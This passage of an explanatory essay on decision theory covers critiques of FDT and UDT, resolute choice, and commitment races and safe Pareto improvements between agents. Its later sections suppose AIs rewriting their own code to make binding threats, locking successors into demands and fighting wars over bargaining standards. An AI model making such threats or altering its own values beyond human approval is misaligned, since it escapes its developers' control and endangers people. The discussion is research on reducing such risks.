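Under the prior, an agent whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly find no bomb there and save $100. If death is as bad as losing $10¹⁰, the risk of burning has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $10¹⁰, or a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. Left is the better policy as long as death is less bad than losing $10²⁶. But if the agent does see a bomb in Left, following that policy means burning to death to save $100.

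MacAskill concludes that FDT violates what he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent certain of the state of the world and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The principle also forbids paying Omega on tails and paying the driver in the city, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay for self-interested reasons must reject or restrict it.

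Abram Demski, who works on UDT, replied under MacAskill's post that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. He compared the objection to a gambler calling a bet bad because he lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler has no decision left to make, whereas the agent can still take Right and live. Demski also argued that a decision problem should explain how agents get into it. Bomb specifies the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents who take Left almost never see the bomb. If MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, an FDT agent would face a different problem and could take Right.

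MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and prefers hummus. He says that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy and the best act given the evidence differ.

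MacAskill would instead assess acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. On this view, which he calls global CDT, a person should be disposed to pay the driver, but paying is still the wrong act once she is in the city. Demski objects that agents who follow CDT or EDT would, if they could, switch to FDT for many later problems, while agents who follow FDT would keep using it. He says that distinguishing acts from dispositions makes this asymmetry clearer but doesn't remove it.

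MacAskill also argues that it is often indeterminate whether a prediction depends on the agent's choice in the way FDT requires. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and a predictor goes by nationality. She isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so an FDT agent would apparently treat her forecast as merely correlated with its choice and take both boxes. If she relied more and more on a model of the agent, FDT's advice would suddenly switch at some point. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which algorithm a process runs. A foreign calculator that adds a minus sign wherever ours has none could be computing something different, or the same thing in another notation. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility switches its advice when two options are nearly equal, and that one-boxing against very crude predictors may not be right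 anyway. He agrees that saying what depends on an algorithm is a serious unsolved problem. An FDT agent therefore needs to know how Omega made its forecast, as well as how accurate the forecast is.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists had studied conflicts between plans and later preferences long before UDT. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later and picks the best plan that it will carry out. In one of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar. The best plan would be to go and not drink, but she expects she would give in, so she stays home. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even when it would now prefer to do something else. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

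A sophisticated chooser that hears about Omega's game before the toss reasons backwards from tails, correctly foresees that it would refuse to pay, and rules out "pay on tails" as infeasible. Its remaining option, refusing, has an expected value of zero. It is consistent over time, because it never adopts a plan that it will later abandon. Yet before Omega examines it, it would pay up to $4,950 for a binding contract, since the contract would make "pay on tails" feasible again. An agent can therefore want to bind itself without having made a planning error or being inconsistent over time, though the sophisticated chooser still ends up with less on average than a resolute agent.

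Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can. Some depend on whether it is rational not to reconsider a plan. According to others, an agent should evaluate its ways of deliberating and then act on the most beneficial one, even against its present preferences.

Those who side with the sophisticated chooser can blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this line about Eve in 2004: her reasoning is sound, and she suffers only because she cannot bind herself. Meacham notes that binding could mean having an extra option or having extra willpower, and that their defence needs the extra option. He then rejects the defence. An Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and how well she does there is no excuse for advice that leads to disaster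 here. The excuse would work if no decision rule could have done better without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can. His *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to follow the strategy S that maximises

Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for world w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu is its initial utility function. The agent does what it would have bound itself to do, as in UDT. Meacham's rule does not mention algorithms, and it comes in a causal and an evidential version.

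A resolute agent, in McClennen's sense, carries out a plan it has made. In Nesov's story of the mugging, Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed, so the agent may never have made a plan about it. An agent that follows cohesive decision theory still pays, because the theory requires no earlier plan, foresight or willpower.

### What gives the prior its authority?

Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He replies that this objection is circular if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities. He thinks we should accept a decision rule because it gives intuitively correct advice. By that test, however, Bomb counts against his rule, although the hitchhiker case supports it.

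It is also unclear which probabilities count as initial. Meacham thinks that using the first ones an agent ever held would be arbitrary, and he prefers those it ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set. The choice can change the verdict. If p is the prior probability of heads, paying Omega is the better policy when

10,000p > 100(1 − p),

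that is, when p is greater than 1/101. An agent whose prior already made tails almost certain should refuse even by its own prior. Two agents that both know the coin landed tails can therefore get opposite advice because one of them counts that knowledge as part of its prior and the other counts it as evidence.

Dai answers by treating the prior as part of what the agent wants, so an updateless agent still cares about the heads world as much as it did before the toss. But an agent might care only about the world it is in. Once such an agent has seen tails, it gives no weight to what would have happened on heads, and it has no reason to pay just because paying was once the best policy. Its earlier self would have wanted it to pay, but only because that self did not yet know which world was real.

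A related difficulty concerns *indexical* values, which refer to oneself, here and now. A commenter on MacAskill's post asks what the simulation in Bomb saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction depended only on what the agent does when Left is empty. The agent's response to a visible bomb then affects only its own survival, and UDT recommends Right. The case is difficult only if the simulation saw a bomb too, because the agent then can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent takes Right, since its choice does it no harm if it is the simulation, and taking Left will burn it to death if it is real.

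A UDT agent cannot reason in this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which individual in them is the agent. It must in effect care about its copies as much as about itself. The comment's author thinks this may suit an AI, which need not have selfish values, but that humans plausibly do have them. Another commenter replied that a selfish person would still choose to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The answer was that she had not in fact bound herself, and that it is hard to say why she shouldn't take Right unless selfish values can be shown to be mistaken.

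Indexical values create conflicts over time even without a predictor. Before someone is copied, she may want either copy to give up $1 so that the other gains $100. Afterwards, a copy that cares only about itself will refuse. In 2023 Dai put this conflict first in a list of unsolved problems for his own theory. He wrote that UDT avoids it only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, although humans seem to have them, and that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track.

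### Loyalty to a past self

If the policy requires something other than the best act, Schmied suggests in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that one could keep the policy and stop calling it a requirement of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it can be good to bind oneself before a prediction. Schmied proposes a general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that keeping the money would be the rational act. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the agent can avoid death by spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. She weeps and reaches for the harmless box, but cannot take it because she would be betraying herself.

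The proposal gives nearly the same advice as FDT without requiring anyone to call it rational to burn. Schmied does not think it succeeds, because he doubts that anyone can justify the advice without a view about which possible worlds are real. The proposal also makes the reason to pay depend on the agent's history, since an agent that never made the commitment has no promise to honour when Omega asks for the $100. Even an agent that did make it can influence only later forecasts. Schmied answers that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for earlier forecasts to matter.

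## Should an agent commit before it learns?

In the cases so far, only one side makes forecasts. When two agents forecast each other, each can gain by fixing its behaviour before it learns what the other will do. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents could therefore commit much too early, with disastrous results for all of them.

### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument is about *consequentialists*, which Kokotajlo defines as agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores history. It doesn't care, for example, whether its options are bad because somebody has threatened it. The argument goes as follows:

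1. If a consequentialist knows of a commitment, and resisting would cost it more than yielding, it yields. Concern for its reputation may stop it, but not if the stakes are high enough.
2. A consequentialist will also threaten others if it expects them to yield and not to retaliate.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to consequentialists that learn of its commitment before making their own.
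4. So each agent has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.
5. Agents that commit this early know little about each other, and their commitments may clash.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver does best to swerve. But if both drivers do this, they crash.

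An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, whatever the date. Suppose one driver throws away her steering wheel on Monday, and the other, who hasn't heard, throws away his on Tuesday. Committing earlier gives her no advantage, because an agent yields only to commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Both drivers count as first, since neither knew of the other's commitment when making their own.

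Kokotajlo also describes two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet and go to war. To see how the standards can clash, suppose they have 100 units of a resource to divide, and the Nash AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI 33 and the other AI 67, about two thirds of the most each could use. If each AI insists on its share under its own standard, they demand 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is a bully.

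Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent that sees this coming may not choose a better commitment. It will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of influencing others sooner, and the wish for influence will make it commit earlier than would otherwise be best. It may then understand less than we do when it commits. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among humans by arguing that an AI could make a lasting and credible commitment by altering its own code, and that it might be harder to retaliate against. He adds that humans do fight and threaten each other, especially under anarchy. He hopes that any AI that rushed into a commitment would also fall for many other bad arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be too incompetent to do harm, but he would not count on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

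Yudkowsky has objected that only agents that respond foolishly to commitments get into these races. Suppose he and another agent have $10 to divide, and the other agent demands $6. If he refuses, neither gets anything. If he thought $5 each was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent would then expect slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 from its demand, so it would gain nothing by committing early. Because he turns down $4 about one time in six, Yudkowsky is not acting as a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. Kokotajlo accepted that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build would. Dai did not know how to turn the example into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that he could not derive one from first principles.

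Yudkowsky's method deters opponents that foresee it. An opponent that has already committed to demanding $6 because it expected everyone to give in will not back down, so about one time in six both sides get nothing. Two agents that use the method can also clash if they disagree about what is fair.

### Thinking as a way of learning

An agent can learn of an opponent's commitment without observing anything. A driver in a game of Chicken who thinks carefully about his opponent may work out that she is going to throw out her steering wheel, and from then on his best response is to swerve. He might have done better to commit before thinking about her.

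In a variant of counterfactual mugging, calculation takes the place of observation. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) replaces Omega's coin with a digit of the binary expansion of π. Suppose a 1 counts as tails, so that Omega asks for the $100, and a 0 counts as heads. An agent that has not calculated the digit thinks both equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. If the agent then calculates the digit, gets 1 and updates on the result, it refuses to pay. The case for paying is even weaker here than in the original, because the coin could have landed heads but the digit could not have been 0.

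A *logically updateless* agent pays. It doesn't update on its observations or on the results of its own reasoning, and it chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before that reasoning. Those probabilities depend on how much it had already worked out. With unlimited time to think, it would be certain of every digit of π and would have no reason to pay. To be logically updateless, a real agent must choose when to stop thinking and fix its policy.

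Kokotajlo compares this step to "making a bunch of commitments all at once". The agent uses its existing prior to settle how it will respond to threats and offers it has not yet thought about. He thinks the pressure to take this step is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate work out what the others would do and adjust to it. Because the others are in effect reading the agent's thoughts, it cannot bluff, and it gains by committing before it thinks further. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, but he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

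An agent could instead update on everything it calculates and on nothing it observes. It would pay Omega in the coin case and refuse in the π case, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But an opponent that committed early could rely on such an agent to work out the commitment and yield.

### The exchange between Soto and Yudkowsky

Martín Soto, who worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, argued in 2024 that being updateless does not get agents out of commitment races. In a game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her opponent does and dares only if he swerves will never crash. But if he knows her strategy, he will dare and she will swerve. He might have swerved if she had been certain to dare. Making her action depend on his lets her respond well to whatever he does, but it also gives him a way to control her.

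Soto considers this trade-off fundamental. An agent cannot avoid it by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, an opponent can exploit the dependence, and if it does not, the agent is being updateless. The agent must therefore use its prior to decide when an action should depend on a piece of information. An agent that expects mostly timid opponents will commit to daring, and one that expects many stubborn opponents will wait and see. According to Soto, no rule that is independent of the prior resolves the trade-off.

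Yudkowsky replied that an agent afraid to learn did not match his understanding of updatelessness. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information doesn't harm it. It needs to stay ignorant only if another agent punishes it for learning, and the punisher would itself lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had caricatured it as scared of information for the sake of illustration. He and Yudkowsky both accept that more information cannot lower the ex ante value of the best policy if nobody reacts to the learning itself. They disagree about whether highly intelligent agents will end up with compatible policies. Yudkowsky expects that they will, but Soto says he has seen no convincing argument for this. He argues that two agents with different priors can each choose a policy that is good according to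 their own prior and still crash.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto notes that as a machine gets better at Go, a human opponent stays equally strong, but a copy of the machine becomes harder to beat. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy, because smarter agents are better both at cooperating and at getting a larger share for themselves. Their ability to cooperate might grow faster than their ability to compete, but that is a further assumption. If Yudkowsky is right, an updateless agent need not avoid learning, but several such agents may still do badly together.

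### Discovering a new kind of opponent

An agent's prior may leave out some kinds of opponent altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examine this possibility with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees whether the predictor dares or swerves, and then makes her own move. A crash is worth −10 to her, swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, and daring when it swerves is worth 0. A normal predictor foresees her policy and swerves if she would answer a dare with a dare. If she would swerve, it dares. A crazy predictor dares regardless. Let p be the probability Alice gives to its being crazy:

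| Alice's response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Daring is the better policy if p is below 1/10. At p = 1/20, for instance, it is worth −0.5. An agent that updates swerves whatever p is, because once the predictor has dared, swerving is worth −1 and daring leads to a crash. Daring has the same drawback as taking the box with the bomb. If Alice's policy is to dare, only a crazy predictor will dare against her, so when she sees a dare she knows that her policy will make her crash.

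Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring and expects to get 0. The predictor dares, and she then realizes that some predictors might dare regardless. This is an example of *awareness growth*, in which an agent thinks of a possibility for the first time and so has no prior probability for it. Alice cannot use conditioning to work out how likely the new possibility is, because conditioning only redistributes probability among the possibilities she started with.

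Macé and colleagues distinguish two responses to the discovery. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores it and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with, given the possibilities it now knows of, and adopts the best policy under that revised prior. If Alice decides she should have considered both kinds of predictor equally likely, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. An open-minded agent is still updateless, because it does not condition the revised prior on what it has seen. If Alice's revised p were 1/20, she would go on daring even though the predictor had just dared.

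The right value for p is hard to determine. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Critics object that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. The rule would not help Alice anyway, because it does not directly limit the probability of a new possibility.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. It foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1. If she were closed-minded, it would swerve and she would get 0. She can avoid this exploitation only by a policy of continuing to dare, which is worth −5 by her revised prior. With these numbers, Alice cannot do what is best by the revised prior without being exploitable.

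Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, and accept that others can sometimes exploit it. This is reasonable if Alice trusts the revised prior, since she would otherwise accept a one-in-two chance of a crash to deny a normal predictor a gain that lowers her payoff by 1. But they note that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for example if others found a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment in a commitment race.

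### Learning which prior to trust

Demski defends open-mindedness with a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent every week. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who were happy to pay at first would feel foolish, particularly if Omega was using a digit of π instead of a coin.

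He argues that an updateless agent with a broad prior may also fail to learn what situation it is in. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance that it will live on Earth and a 50% chance that it will live in a world of lizards who reward agents for having a policy of refusing to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, refusing is the better policy. The agent then refuses on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior includes many such possibilities, and an updateless agent may keep acting on them.

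Demski considers a rule he calls *eventual learning*, in which the agent applies UDT with a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually incorporates every observation. The agent would stop paying on the old coin but could still pay when Omega tossed a new one. Demski offers the rule mainly to illustrate the conflict between UDT and learning, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality. The rule would not remove the problem in a long series of games of Chicken, because an opponent committed to daring could wait until the agent updated on that commitment and began to yield.

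An obvious objection is that any agent that updates has a reason to modify itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would not modify itself either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results, for several versions of UDT, on when agents would keep their properties over time.

Demski's main argument is that agents can be unsure which prior they endorse. In his example, programmers want an AI to act on the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. If the AI acted on an even mixture of the two, the result could be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, so the programmers would want it to find out which is right and update on that. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior to use. He concludes that an agent should revise its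 prior as it learns which one is correct, though he has no exact rule for when to do this and when to remain updateless. This gives an agent a reason not to freeze its first prior, but a rival that has already frozen its own can still exploit the delay.

### Limiting the damage

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) contains a proposal for ending the races. An agent has no need to hurry, on this view, because it can put off simulating its opponent until it has thought carefully and committed itself. Two agents might each decide, without looking, what share of a pie to demand. If each demands 49%, both get what they want. If each demands 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share x satisfies

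x = 49 − ½(51 − x),

so x = 47. Without the further penalty, an agent could demand 70% at no risk to itself, since it would still keep 49% if the other side turned out not to be a pushover.

The losses are small only if the demands nearly match. When both sides demand 60%, the same rule leaves each with 20%.

The proposal's author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception, under which it yields to any opponent that made an irrevocable demand before that opponent could have known about the exception. If agents do this, an opponent that commits rashly, without working out how others will respond, gets what it wants. Yet adding the exception seems harmless to the agent, because yielding avoids a fight and the exception cannot have encouraged opponents who didn't know of it. After finding this flaw, the author claimed only that the scheme might stop a small overlap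 from turning into a disaster.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, have tried to make clashes less harmful. The center's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each may fear that if it promised to back down in a clash, the other would exploit the promise by demanding more. The center's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) explains how several ways of guaranteeing compatible demands can fail, but rejects the claim that such failures are inevitable or rational.

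A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. If p is the set of strategies they would have used, f(p) the changed set, and uᵢ the payoff to agent i, then

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p under consideration.

For example, suppose one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree to fight without the device if bargaining fails, or to honour the result of a simulated war. An AI could also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that the original AI doesn't care about, so that others threaten that goal instead. None of these options requires the AIs to agree on what is fair or change their demands.

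Such agreements reduce the harm from a clash but don't settle who should get what. They could also encourage agents to demand more. In Alice's game, if a crash had a payoff of −1 instead of −10, always daring would be worth −p, which is better than −1 unless she was certain that the predictor was crazy, so she would dare far more readily. To avoid this, agents have to bargain as though a clash were still as bad as before, and convince each other that they are doing so.

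*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part in a safe Pareto improvement that would leave no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything. The result assumes that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and that agents don't expect an opponent that opts out to punish them for taking part. It also assumes that agents commit independently, although in a commitment race an agent may hope to influence others by announcing its commitment first. DiGiovanni thinks the main argument may survive without independent commitment, but says that this needs checking.

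Agents may also want different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page (2026) lists this as an obstacle to using them, along with the incentive to make higher demands and the possibility that an agent will opt out to look aggressive. DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that a hasty commitment could rule them out. For example, if a developer forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that killed everyone who could approve the change. Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, which would give agents a reason to commit to them early.
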